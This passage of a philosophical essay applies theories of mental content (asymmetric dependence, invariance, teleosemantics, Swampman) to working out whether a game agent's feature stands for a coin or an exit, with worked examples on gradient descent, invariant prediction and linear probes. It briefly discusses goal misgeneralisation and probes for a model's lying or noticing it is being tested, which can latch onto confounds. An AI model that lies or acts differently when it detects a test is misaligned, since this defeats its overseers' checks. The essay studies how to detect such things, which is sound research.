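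Condition 3 applies only to things that cause F *as* the things they are. If F fires at an exit because there is a coin on it, the exit hasn't caused F as an exit. In the training levels we can't tell whether exits ever cause F as exits, so we don't know whether condition 3 applies to them. But F also fired in all 100 scenes with an exit and no coin, so something about exits other than the coin can cause it.

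The dependence in condition 3 must also hold at a single time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean "food". Similarly, even if F responds to exits only because reaching them used to earn the coin's reward, that history isn't enough to make F stand for coins. If we prevented coins from causing F now, exits might still cause it, just as the bell might still make the dog salivate for a while after food no longer did.

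To apply the test to the finished agent, suppose that it has one detector for coins and another for exits, or a single detector that responds to both. Four ways of wiring them to F would produce the same activity in the training levels:

| Wiring | If coins stop causing F | If exits stop causing F | What F stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exit detector activates the coin detector, which activates F | exits stop too | coins still cause F | coin |
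| The coin detector activates the exit detector, which activates F | exits still cause F | coins stop too | exit |
| Each detector activates F separately | exits still cause F | coins still cause F | no asymmetry |
| A single detector responds to a look that coins and exits share | exits stop too | coins stop too | no asymmetry |

All of these arrangements lead to the same moves in the training levels, so they earn the same reward. An agent trained only where the coin and exit coincide may therefore lack the asymmetry that the theory relies on.

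With separate detectors, we might conclude that F stands for "coin or exit", which could be correct, since COIN-OR-EXIT was one of the candidate goals. A shared detector is a harder case, similar to one that the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa discussed in 1994. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once couldn't tell them apart and called both "jade". Anything that stopped jadeite from causing the thought "jade" would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa. Because each link depends on the other, the thought can't mean either mineral under Fodor's conditions. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's analysis, it can't mean "jade" either, because breaking the link with jade breaks the links with both minerals, and breaking either of those breaks the link with jade. When the detector is shared, Fodor's conditions likewise give F no content, so they leave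 open what it stands for.

### Where do we cut?

Even for the agent in the first row of the table, whether the exit link depends on the coin link varies with where we break the coin link. In that agent, exits activate the coin detector, which activates F. If we disconnect the detector from F, neither coins nor exits can cause F, as the theory requires. But if we instead redraw the coins so that the detector misses them, coins no longer cause F, while exits still activate the detector and cause F.

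*Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* objects more generally that the law that is supposed to fix a symbol's content can fail while the other laws still hold. It also argues that Fodor can't just stipulate a case that meets his conditions, and must show that the laws behind actual thoughts depend on each other as those conditions require.

Fodor's reply to a related objection suggests how he might choose between the cuts. Ned Block had pointed out that "cow" could have meant "tree". If it had, trees would cause the word and cows wouldn't, so the other causes of "cow" wouldn't all depend on cows. Fodor answered, in a passage Mariano quotes, that the dependence holds only when all else is equal. Block's world needs two changes, one to break the link with cows and another to create a link with trees. A world with only the first change is closer to ours, and in it nothing causes "cow". Similarly,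 a researcher could retrain the coin agent until F fired at monsters instead of coins, but this wouldn't show that F had never stood for coins.

The theory now needs a measure of which changes are smaller. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, argues that no suitable measure is available. He imagines a liquid, XYZ, that people can't distinguish from water. Fodor wants water to be the cause of the thought "water" in the closest world where only one of the two liquids causes it. He argues that a world where only XYZ causes it requires an extra change, because we intend to use "water" for the kind of stuff found around us, and there we would have to intend something else. But the physical changes may be unequal too. A tiny alteration to our noses might make XYZ smell foul and so easy to pick out, while nothing so simple would work for water. We could count the change of intention as large enough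 to outweigh this, but only by using facts about meaning to explain meaning.

The difficulty is easier to see in a network, where we could measure distance by how much the weights have to change. Suppose coins are the only round yellow things in the game, while the wall at the exit looks much like other walls. A small change might make F respond only to coins, while a large one might be needed to make it respond only to exits. By this measure F would stand for coins, but only because of how the game is drawn. The measure could give the same result for an agent whose F had responded only to walls.

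### Other causes of the same state

Several other objections concern causes that don't fit Fodor's pattern. Adams and Aizawa pointed out that an electrode could trigger someone's "dog" state even if dogs couldn't. If electrodes can trigger nearly every brain state, condition 3 will rarely hold, and the theory will seldom apply to real brains. The problem is routine in neural networks, since a researcher can switch on F directly, whether or not coins activate it. It would be more sensible to consider only causes that reach F through the agent's normal input than to limit condition 3 to actual causes. Under that limit, the first intervention on F would remove the theory's grounds for saying that F stands for coins, which is absurd.

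But that restriction brings back the distance problem. Coins cause F only through pixels, and coin-like pixels would cause F even without a coin. If we changed how the game draws coins, they would stop causing F, but the old pixel pattern would still cause it. The link between coins and F depends on the link between pixels and F, and not the reverse, so F should stand for coin-like pixels.

Fodor replied that no definite list of sensory patterns could play this role for people. Someone with the right background knowledge can recognise a cow from almost any glimpse, sound or smell, so the list of patterns that lead to "cow" is endless, and he denied that a simple symbol could stand for an endless list. Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenge this reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. Fodor's reply looks weaker for the coin agent than for people. A screen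 of fixed size can show only finitely many pictures, so the list of pictures that activate F is finite, though enormous.

Background knowledge also causes trouble for Fodor's own theory. Boghossian argues that, under this theory, a state can mean "magpie" only if there is a nearby possible situation in which only magpies cause it. But someone who sees a currawong, a similar bird, may think "magpie" because they believe there are no currawongs in the country. Almost any belief could lead to the same mistake, so we would have to exclude an endless list of beliefs to certify that only magpies can cause the thought. The coin agent may have few states that could interfere in this way, but a language model that has learned a great deal about the world might have as many as a person.

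Condition 2, which requires an actual history, also has limits. Fodor introduced it to exclude look-alikes that have never caused the state in question. If a liquid that people can't distinguish from water exists only on Pluto, it has never made anyone think "water", so it doesn't affect the word's meaning. Boghossian replies that traces of the liquid could instead be in our lakes. It would then have caused the thought, but intuitively it would still be an impurity, not water. The condition can't exclude exits either, because they were present every time F fired in training. It also implies that no simple symbol can stand for something that doesn't exist, such as a unicorn, which is an awkward restriction for a theory we hope to apply to goals.

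Mariano raises the opposite difficulty, that one cause has many effects. If horses cause people to produce both "horse" and "cow", we have to explain why only "horse" expresses the property of being a horse. Fodor's conditions apply to a symbol that someone has already picked out. A coin on the screen will change thousands of activations, and the theory doesn't explain why we should ask about the content of F rather than that of an overlapping direction or a combination of several.

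Finally, critics asked why asymmetric dependence should exist at all. Saying that foxes cause "dog" because "dog" means dog and foxes look like dogs assumes the meaning that the theory was supposed to explain. This objection is weaker for a network with the wiring in the table's first row, where a connection from one detector to another would produce the dependence. A researcher could describe that connection without mentioning meaning.

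*"X" means X* (1992), a review of Fodor's book, concluded that even his revised conditions do not work. The conditions are still useful in a way that a simple correlation is not, because they lead us to examine the order of the links inside the system. But in an agent like this one, we may find no order, or one that depends on where we look.

Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory doesn't use hypothetical cuts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it assigns to a mental term whichever natural kind has most reliably triggered it, counting only actual encounters. In the 1,000 training scenes, F fired at all 500 coins and all 500 exits, so they tie. In the larger set of 1,200 scenes, F fired at 520 of 600 coins (87%) and all 600 exits, so the theory would pick the exit. But Rupert limited the theory to natural kinds such as water or dogs, which is how it excludes a contrived candidate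 like "an exit, or a coin against a tall wall". Coins and exits in a video game are hardly natural kinds either, so we would need some other reason to exclude the contrived one.

### Lawfulness as a matter of degree

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), a book about causal explanation rather than mental content, the philosopher of science James Woodward dropped the demand for a sharp line between laws and accidents. He argued that a generalisation can be explanatory if it is invariant, meaning that it still holds when we change its variables in certain ways. For example, a spring's pull grows in proportion to how far we stretch it, until we stretch it too far. This relation isn't a universal law, but within that range we can use it to work out what would happen if we stretched the spring by a different amount.

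The changes have to be interventions. Woodward counts a change to one variable as an intervention with respect to a second variable only if any effect it has on the second goes through the first, and it doesn't coincide with some other cause of the second. An intervention can change the world as well as an internal state. Moving the coin and leaving everything else in place is an intervention on the coin's position, but loading a new training level isn't, because the exit moves with the coin.

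We can describe how lawful a mapping is by listing the changes under which it holds. Suppose F fires at exits wherever the coin is and however long the level is, but stops when someone repaints the end wall. Another feature, H, still fires at exits after the repainting but fails in very long levels. Both mappings are more lawful than one that fails as soon as the coin moves. Neither is more lawful than the other, because each holds under a change that breaks the other. H is the more reliable feature for someone who plans to use the agent in repainted levels.

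In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to language models. They want interpretability researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow, and which hypotheses their evidence can't distinguish. They call a set of such hypotheses an equivalence class. For example, COIN, EXIT and COIN-OR-EXIT form an equivalence class when all the evidence comes from the training levels.

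Joshi and colleagues give the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of samples that differ in one or more concepts. Under its assumptions, the method provably recovers the concepts that vary, though not their order or scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it won't recover them separately. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet, because only one is magnetised.

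Their paper also distinguishes an intervention's effect over a set of prompts from the effect it would have had on one particular prompt. Evidence for the first does not establish the second without a model of how the system works. The claim that F would have fired in this level if the coin had been elsewhere concerns a single case, so moving the coin in 500 other levels supports it only if those levels resemble this one in whatever affects F.

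### Invariant prediction with numbers

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned invariance into a statistical procedure in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016). A researcher collects data from several environments, chooses a variable to explain, and tests whether each set of possible predictors, including the empty set, has the same relation to that variable in every environment. The procedure keeps only the predictors that appear in every set that passes.

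Suppose that F is now a noisy detector of exits. It fires in 90% of scenes with an exit and 10% of scenes without one, and coins make no difference. In environment A, half of the 1,000 scenes have an exit, and a coin appears in 450 of those and in 50 of the others. In environment B, only 300 of the 1,000 scenes have an exit, and a coin appears in 100 of those and in 400 of the others. F would fire at these rates:

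| Scenes | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 50% | 34% |
| Coin in view | 82% | 26% |
| No coin in view | 18% | 42% |
| Exit in view | 90% | 90% |
| No exit in view | 10% | 10% |

In environment A alone, the coin looks like an excellent predictor of F. In environment B, F fires less often when a coin is in view than when one isn't. The empty set fails because F's overall rate changes between environments, and the set containing only the coin fails too. The set containing only the exit passes, as does the set containing both, since the coin adds nothing once we know about the exit. The exit is the only predictor in both passing sets, so the procedure returns it.

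The result changes if the coin is at the exit in every scene of both environments. The overall firing rate still changes from 50% to 34%, so the empty set fails, but the coin alone, the exit alone, and the two together all pass. No predictor appears in all three sets, so the procedure returns nothing. This is better than a confident guess, and more scenes of the same kind wouldn't change it.

Peters and his co-authors prove that, with a probability the researcher sets in advance, such as 95%, everything the procedure returns is a genuine cause. The basic form of this result assumes that the change of environment doesn't directly affect the variable being explained, and that no unmeasured factor affects both that variable and its predictors. The second assumption is harder to satisfy here. If F responds to the texture of the end wall, and the researcher recorded only coins and exits, the exit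 will pass because the texture always moves with it. The researcher still has to think of the texture before they can vary it.

Invariance alone doesn't establish what F stands for either. Pixels meet this criterion better than coins or exits do, as they did with correlation, because the relation between pixels and F stays the same when coins are moved, levels are lengthened or walls are repainted. Invariance also doesn't settle whether it is an error for a feature to stop firing at a repainted wall.

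### How tightly can two properties go together?

What kind of evidence could separate a goal from its correlate depends on how invariant the link between them is. If they occur together because of a quirk of the sample, more data may be enough. If they occur together because the developers placed every coin at an exit, someone must build a new level with the coin elsewhere. Other regularities, such as the solid end wall, are part of the game itself and hold until someone changes the game.

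When a law of nature ties two properties together, no one can build a case that separates them. An object's weight at a given place is proportional to its inertia (its resistance to being pushed), so a robot that seeks the heaviest object and one that seeks the object with the most inertia will always choose the same thing. A simulation could separate weight from inertia, but it would test how the robot responds to simulated inputs, not to a physically possible object. Boghossian describes a similar case in which the laws do allow a difference, but only under conditions such as the interior of a black hole, where no human could survive long enough to detect it.

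With triangular and trilateral tiles, even the simulation is impossible.

| Why the properties go together | Example | Can a separating case exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence in a sample | Every coin in 20 sampled scenes is near a crate | Yes, and a larger sample will probably contain one |
| Regularity of one dataset | Every training level has its coin at the exit | Yes, but someone must build or find a level outside the dataset |
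| Regularity of an environment | Every level the game can generate ends in a solid wall | Yes, but only if someone changes the game or the agent leaves it |
| Law of nature | Weight at a given place and inertia | Not physically, though someone can describe or simulate one |
| Logical necessity | Triangular and trilateral | No, although the network may compute the two differently |

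## Can training history or use settle what a feature stands for?

We can know exactly which changes to a level stop F from firing and still not know when F is wrong. If F fires at a coin against a tall wall, we can call this a mistake only if we have a standard for what F should do. Biology has such standards. A heart that can't pump is defective because pumping is its function. Teleosemantics applies the same idea to representation. On this view, a state stands for whatever it has the function of standing for, and error is a kind of malfunction.

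Most teleosemanticists think the function comes from selection. It can't come from anyone's intentions, because intentions are themselves meaningful, so the theory would be explaining meaning by appeal to meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a trait's function is roughly the effect for which selection favoured earlier traits of the same type. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so the thumping is a by-product. A trait can also keep a function it can't perform. For example, secreting melatonin is still the function of a pineal gland that is too damaged to do it.

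Dretske revised his theory along these lines in 1986, so that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He noticed at once that this function can be ambiguous. Some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets, which guide them along the earth's magnetic field down into oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim upwards and die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but if their function is to indicate local magnetic north, they did so correctly. Selection favoured both, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

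### The frog and the fly

The best-known case of this kind is a frog that flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. The target is usually an insect but sometimes a speck of dirt. What does the brain state that triggers the flick stand for?

Fodor used the frog to argue against teleosemantics. If flies and small, dark, moving things always coincided where frogs evolved, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other, so selection could not have favoured a fly detector over a detector of small, dark, moving things. The usual reply is that selection is causal, as the heart example shows, and can separate two properties that always occur together if only one of them did any good. The reply is sound, but it doesn't settle the frog's case, because neither property is a by-product like the heart's thumping. Food nourished the frog, and the frog got it by responding to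 small, dark, moving things.

Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use the state, which she calls its consumers, such as the frog's prey-catching system. On her view, the state stands for what had to be true of the world on the past occasions when this system's use of it helped frogs survive. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so the state stands for frog food, and a snap at dirt results from an error. The state need not have been reliable, as long as it coincided with food often enough to be useful. But critics point out that the fly also had to be free of dangerous infection, and that no crow could be nearby. If the content includes every condition of success, it becomes absurdly specific.

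Karen Neander argues that a state stands for whatever the systems that produce it were selected to respond to. A frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value, so it can't have been selected to do so. It does respond to size, darkness and motion, so on her theory its state stands for something small, dark and moving, and a healthy frog that snaps at dirt has made no visual error. The theory still allows for errors, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand. Neander answers the distance problem by arguing that the eye responds to reflected light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round, so the state stands for the object.

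In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) agrees with Millikan that use matters more than causes, but he worries about which effect in the chain should count. Catching an insect helps the frog only if it swallows the insect, digests it and eventually reproduces, so the frog's state might equally stand for "stomach filler" or "reproduction enhancer". He therefore looks for the effect specific to each component. If a frog catches a fly but can't swallow it, the prey-catching system has still done its job. That system's specific function is to catch flying insects, so the state stands for a flying insect in a certain direction.

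Papineau thinks Neander wrongly assumes that a healthy animal can't misrepresent something merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. This is their main disagreement, and it applies directly to an agent in a level where the coin has been moved. Nothing inside the agent has broken, so we have to decide whether F is now misrepresenting something or working properly in a place where that no longer helps the agent.

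Other philosophers don't choose between the candidates. Nicholas Agar combined them into "small, dark, moving food", and Daniel Dennett regards the indeterminacy as harmless in a creature as simple as a frog. Not choosing is acceptable for frogs, but not for a system whose candidate goals lead to different outcomes.

### Gradient descent as the selecting process

Networks have no evolutionary ancestors, but many teleosemanticists already accept that learning can confer functions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat training as a form of artificial selection and propose that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They use this to argue that language models meet the teleosemantic condition for having representations at all. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation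 Genesis*, doubts that any such argument can work, because teleosemantics, like its main rivals, relies at some step on concepts that apply only to systems already organised to represent. Even if Goldstein and Levinstein are right, we still have to find out what a particular feature stands for.

The analogy with evolution is loose. Natural selection keeps some members of a varied population, whereas gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single network. Reinforcement learning is closer to conditioning, since the agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

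The arithmetic of gradient descent does reproduce the difference between pumping and thumping. Let w be a weight that helps to produce F, let L be the loss, and let η set the size of each step. The part of the update to w that passes through F is

Δw = −η × (∂L/∂F) × (∂F/∂w).

The factor ∂L/∂F measures how much a small change in F would have changed the loss through later layers. If no later layer uses F, this factor is zero, and F is a by-product that training never shaped for its effects. The factor ∂F/∂w depends on the input that w multiplies. Each update therefore combines F's use, which matters to Millikan, with F's sensitivity to input, which matters to Neander.

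We can use this to see what training does with a coin and an exit that always appear together. Suppose that F is a simple sum, F = w_c·c + w_e·e, where c is 1 if a coin is in view, e is 1 if an exit is in view, and each is otherwise 0. The two updates are

Δw_c = −η(∂L/∂F)c and Δw_e = −η(∂L/∂F)e.

In every training scene c equals e, so the two weights always change by the same amount. Training can change their sum but not their difference, which stays at its random starting value however many training scenes are added. If the weights start at 0.1 and 0.3 and training raises their sum to 4, they end at 1.9 and 2.1. A coin alone will then produce about half of F's usual activity, and so will an exit alone.

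A real detector may be more lopsided. Suppose the exit fills more of the screen, so that e is 3 when an exit is in view, while c is still 1 for a coin. Each update changes w_e three times as much as w_c. Since w_e also multiplies an input three times as large, the exit's contribution to F grows nine times as fast as the coin's. F could become an exit detector just because exits are big, even though the rewards never favoured exits over coins.

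The reward rule checks only whether the agent has touched the coin, but that doesn't show that training selected only for coins and that reaching the exit was a by-product. The agent touched the coin by running to the exit, just as the frog got its food by snapping at small, dark, moving things. Neander makes the same point with a gene in antelopes. The gene changed the shape of haemoglobin, which increased oxygen uptake, which let the antelope graze on higher ground, which improved its nutrition. Selection favoured the gene for the whole chain. Similarly, running to the exit and touching the coin both belong to the chain of effects that led to reward.

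### What the agent's features would stand for

F fired at all 100 lone exits and at 20 of the 100 lone coins, and those 20 coins all lay against a tall wall. If we follow Millikan, we look at the training episodes in which later layers used F and the agent earned a reward. There was always a coin where the agent ran, and an exit without a coin would have earned no reward, so F stands for a coin. If we follow Neander, we look at what the layers that produce F can detect. They respond to exits and the walls that go with them, and seem not to respond to coins as such. Training can't have selected them for a sensitivity they never had, so F stands for an exit.

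These answers give very different counts of F's mistakes. If F stands for a coin, it gave 100 false alarms and missed 80 coins, which makes 180 errors in 200 scenes. If it stands for an exit, it made 20 errors. Both theories explain how F can be wrong, which the crude causal theory could not do, but they differ on when it is wrong. If F were the simple sum with nearly equal weights, Neander's theory would also fail to settle whether F stands for a coin or an exit, because F would be sensitive to both and training would have favoured both sensitivities.

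Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a similar uncertainty about a classifier trained on photographs with and without stop signs. The classifier presumably responds to some complicated property of the pixels that most of the stop-sign photographs had and most of the others lacked. A few pieces of coloured tape can remove this property from a stop sign. People usually call the result a misclassification, but Cappelen and Dever point out that this is right only if the system was a stop-sign detector in the first place.

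Papineau's account of desires applies more directly to goals. On this account, the content of a desire is the result it has the function of producing, which is the result that led past selection to favour the ability to form that desire. Thirst, for instance, has the specific job of getting water into the body, and it has done that job even if the stomach then malfunctions. The contents of beliefs follow from the contents of desires. If a state leads to behaviour B in pursuit of an end E, it represents whatever condition C ensures that B brings about E. So on this approach we would have to identify the agent's goal before we could say what F stands for.

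Papineau's account avoids two problems that simpler accounts could not solve. The feature G, which keeps the agent pursuing the coin, never varies, so a search for correlations misses it. Papineau's account uses G's effects instead. It also allows for failure. If the agent sometimes falls into lava, lava does not become part of its goal, because falling into lava never led training to strengthen G.

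It is less clear that the account can distinguish COIN from EXIT, because G took the agent to both the coin and the exit in every rewarded episode. When someone moves the coin and the agent runs to the end of the level, G has done everything it did in training, which suggests that its specific function was to get the agent to the end. But we could instead say that its function was to get the coin, just as the function of thirst is to get water and not merely to take someone to the tap.

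If the reward determined what an agent's goal was, an agent that ran past a thousand coins would still have the goal COIN and would just be very bad at achieving it. No agent could have a misgeneralised goal, because its goal would be the rewarded outcome by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a related doubt about human desires. Someone may want sex but not babies, even though selection may have favoured the desire for sex because it led to babies.

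Paul Pietroski imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu, whose predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state stands for the absence of snorf, and she accepts this result. But if someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will run to join them. We can better predict where the kimu will go if we think of them as pursuing red.

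Papineau replies that the answer depends on what else the state does. If it triggers only this escape response, he sees nothing odd in reading it as "free of snorf". If the kimu have a general visual system that also helps them find apples or avoid blood, redness might well be the condition that serves all these ends. A researcher could look for a similar difference in the coin agent by checking whether F feeds one behaviour or several. But this wouldn't solve the prediction problem, because the kimu would run to the flag in either case.

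### Covariance, mapping and tasks

A common objection to teleosemantics is that adding a function to a correlation does not produce anything true or false. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, accept that some versions, possibly including Neander's, define content this way, but argue that Millikan's uses a mapping instead. A natural correlation, such as the one between a tree's rings and its age, exists whether or not anything uses it. A mapping is the correspondence that must hold between a signal and the world for the signal's receiver to do its job, where the sender and receiver have adapted to each other. Mann and Pain call something that merely correlates, as smoke does with fire, a cue. A cue can be misread, but it cannot be false as a signal can.

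The distinction between cues and signals clarifies what a probe measures. The researcher fits the probe after training has ended, so nothing in the network has adapted to it, and the probe uses F as a cue. The later layers, however, trained alongside the layers that produce F. If they rely on F, it is a signal for them, and what it maps to depends on how they use it. A probe with perfect accuracy shows that F covaries with a property, but showing that F maps to that property would require evidence about the later layers.

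A signal can stand for something even when the two are poorly correlated. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and look up when they hear the eagle call. Papineau imagines that clouds and aeroplanes trigger most eagle calls. If failing to look up when there is an eagle does 1,000 times as much harm as looking up, calling is still worthwhile whenever the chance of an eagle is above 1 in 1,000. The call means "eagle" because looking up is useful when there is an eagle. Similarly, a feature that makes the coin agent jump might fire at many harmless orange patches and still stand for lava. A researcher who named it after the inputs that most often activate it would then wrongly call it an orange-patch detector.

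John Haugeland doubted that selection can provide a standard strict enough for truth. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous butterflies around them are yellow. The same detector also makes them avoid generally edible butterflies with a certain pattern of red and green stripes. Haugeland argued that biology gives us no grounds for saying that the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, because normal birds normally respond this way. He thought that genuine representation also requires a commitment to how objects behave, which shows in a readiness to check a colour by more than one method. Mann and Pain answer that such a commitment might itself be a matter of functions, and that Haugeland doesn't argue otherwise. But his example fits the coin agent well, because if every agent from the same training runs to bare exits, we can't call one of them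 abnormal by comparing it with the others.

Nicholas Shea combines success and correlation in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He starts with task functions, which in the cases relevant here are outcomes that a system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions. The past consequences of these outcomes must also have stabilised them, for example through natural selection or learning from feedback. The system performs its task by exploiting relations between its internal states and the world, which may be correlations or structural correspondences like the one between a map and the land. A state may correlate with many things, but its content comes from the relation that explains how the system succeeds at the task.

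Feedback in training stabilised both reaching the exit and touching the coin. Reaching the exit is more robust, because the agent still does it when someone moves the coin. If levels with a moved coin count as relevant conditions, the agent's task is to reach the exit, and F's correlation with exits explains how it succeeds. If only training levels count, both outcomes are equally robust, so robustness doesn't determine which one is the task. Someone who adopts Shea's account therefore has a good reason to build new levels, but still has to decide which levels are relevant.

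| Account | Verdict on the coin agent | What a researcher would inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | F stands for a coin | The reward rule, the later layers that read F, and what was true of the level when their use of F led to reward |
| Neander | F stands for an exit | The training scenes, and the parts of the picture to which F responds |
| Papineau, on desires | G aims at the coin or at the exit, depending on its specific function | The results that led training to strengthen G, and which of these were G's own job |
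| Shea | F stands for an exit if levels with a moved coin count | The feedback in training, the outcomes that persist in new levels, and the correlation that explains success |

### Identical weights, different histories

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined random particles in a swamp coming together to form an exact physical duplicate of himself. This Swampman would talk and act as Davidson did but would have no history of selection. If content depends on selection, Swampman has no beliefs or desires, which many people find hard to believe.

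The exact counterpart for a network would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained agent's weights. Feature F in that network would stand for nothing, even though every probe and intervention would give the same results as in the trained agent. An ordinary copy of a trained network is different, because its weights come from the original's training.

Chance duplicates are too improbable to matter in practice, but we can easily produce two networks with the same weights and different histories. Suppose that one team rewards its agent for touching the coin and another rewards its agent for reaching the exit. Both use the same training levels, where doing one always means doing the other. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average update to the weights θ is proportional to

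E[R(τ) ∇ log p_θ(τ)],

where τ is an episode, R(τ) is its reward, and p_θ(τ) is its probability under the current weights. The two teams' reward rules give the same R(τ) for every possible episode in the training levels, so the updates are the same too. If the teams also start from the same weights and use the same random numbers, they will end up with identical agents.

On Millikan's theory, the first team's F stands for a coin and the second team's F stands for an exit. No probe could detect this difference, and no test level could reveal it, because both agents would run past the same coins. On Neander's theory, F has the same content in both agents, because they respond to the same parts of the picture and trained on the same scenes. The example is therefore mainly a problem for theories that base a feature's content on the reward.

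One reply to Swampman is to accept the conclusion and argue that our intuitions are unreliable. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling a replica of his old car, except that the replica's fuel gauge did not move with the fuel. Nobody designed that gauge to do anything, so it isn't broken, even though we might want to say it is. This reply is reasonable for a network with no history, but both teams' agents have a training history.

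Papineau instead replies that teleosemantics is meant as a discovery about what representation consists in, like the discovery that water is H₂O, and not as an analysis of our everyday concept, so imaginary creatures are no more relevant to it than imaginary molecules are to chemistry. He concedes that teleosemantics would be false if a Swampman really existed. The two agents are not Swampmen, because training produced both. But two teams could build them in an afternoon, so we can't dismiss them as imaginary.

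His more practical argument is that we need history to work out how a complicated mechanism functions. Someone who takes a watch apart will make little progress without considering what its maker meant each part to do. This applies well to networks, even if history does not determine what a feature stands for. If every coin in the training record lies at an exit, a researcher has reason to suspect that the feature stands for EXIT, and can build a new level with the coin away from the exit to test this.

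We could also drop history. According to success semantics, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a belief is true in any circumstances where acting on it would satisfy the agent's desires. Other theories define functions by present or future benefits instead of past ones. These views can give the two teams' agents the same contents. But success semantics takes what the agent desires as given, and that is what we are trying to discover.

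Whether the two agents differ also depends on whose purposes count. Cappelen and Dever raise this question when they consider what would make a state of an AI system an act of applying a property to a thing. They don't present it as a reply to Swampman, but it helps explain why the case is puzzling. They list three candidates: the designers' purposes, whatever promotes the system's own equivalent of survival, and the purposes of the humans and the AI system taken together. The two teams' agents differ if the designers' purposes count, but not if survival does, since anything that kept one agent in use would also keep the other in use. If a games studio used either agent to check that levels can be finished, the joint purpose of the studio and the agent would be to reach the exit.

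Cappelen and Dever don't choose between these kinds of purpose, but they suggest asking which would give us, as interpreters, the most knowledge. For someone who wants to predict where the agents will run, this test seems to favour EXIT for both, whatever the first team intended. A developer on that team who wants to repair its agent might still prefer the designers' purpose, because running past the coin is a fault only by that standard.

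## When does a probe pick up something other than the goal?

Researchers usually find a feature such as F by training a probe, or by ranking thousands of candidates by how well they match a label. Both methods rely on correlation, which can mislead in two ways. Something else may have regularly appeared with the label in the data, as the exit did with the coin, and the feature may track that instead. Or the researcher may have compared so many features that one matched the label by luck. More data of the same kind exposes a lucky match, but it doesn't show whether a feature tracks the label or something that regularly appears with it.

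### How a linear probe works

Suppose a probe has to detect coins in n scenes. For each scene, h is the list of the network's activations, and the label y is 1 if a coin is in view and 0 if not. A linear probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w·h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability of a coin. Training chooses w and b to minimise

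−(1/n) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖².

The first part of the loss is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second part penalises large weights, with a strength set by λ, to discourage the probe from fitting quirks of the sample. Training the probe doesn't change the network being studied. The researcher then tests the probe on scenes left out of its training, counting p > ½ as a prediction of "coin". A non-linear probe replaces w·h + b with a small network, so it can use combinations of activations that a weighted sum would miss.

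A large exit can dominate a probe just as it could dominate F during the agent's training, even if the network has a perfect coin feature. Suppose one activation is +1 when a coin is in view and −1 otherwise, and another is +3 when an exit is in view and −3 otherwise. If the coin and exit coincide in every scene used to train the probe, the exit again contributes nine times as much as the coin. If the researcher then tests the probe on a coin without an exit, the score is proportional to 1 − 9 = −8, so the probe predicts that there is no coin. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the network can't detect coins.

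### A 98% score for the wrong property

Suppose the test set contains 1,000 scenes. The coin and the exit are both present in 490 and both absent in 490. Ten scenes have only a coin, and ten have only an exit. A probe that reads only the exit will score 98% at detecting coins. A probe that reads "coin or exit" will score 99%, because it is wrong only about the ten lone exits. A probe that reads the coin but errs at random 2% of the time will also score 98%.

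Only the 20 separating cases distinguish these probes. The exit probe gets all 20 wrong, the "coin or exit" probe gets 10 right, and the noisy coin probe gets 19 or 20 right. Finding 200 separating cases by sampling more scenes of the same kind would take about 10,000 scenes, so it would be easier to build the 200 directly.

Accidental correlates are harder to see in language models. Suppose a developer trains a deception probe on two sets of conversations, one in which the prompt instructs the model to lie and one in which it doesn't. The probe could score well by detecting the instruction, which accompanies every lie, or the topic, which may do so too. A probe for whether a model has noticed that it is being tested could learn the format of the test prompts, if ordinary prompts look different.

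### Controls for a regular companion

One well-known control addresses a different worry, that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading what the network has already worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes for parts of speech. Their control task gives each word a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trains a probe to predict those tags. The network had no reason to encode them, so a probe that learns them is presumably doing the work itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure as

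selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes had higher selectivity than multi-layer probes with similar accuracy. Probes on one layer of the language model ELMo were about as accurate as probes on a random representation, but had much higher selectivity.

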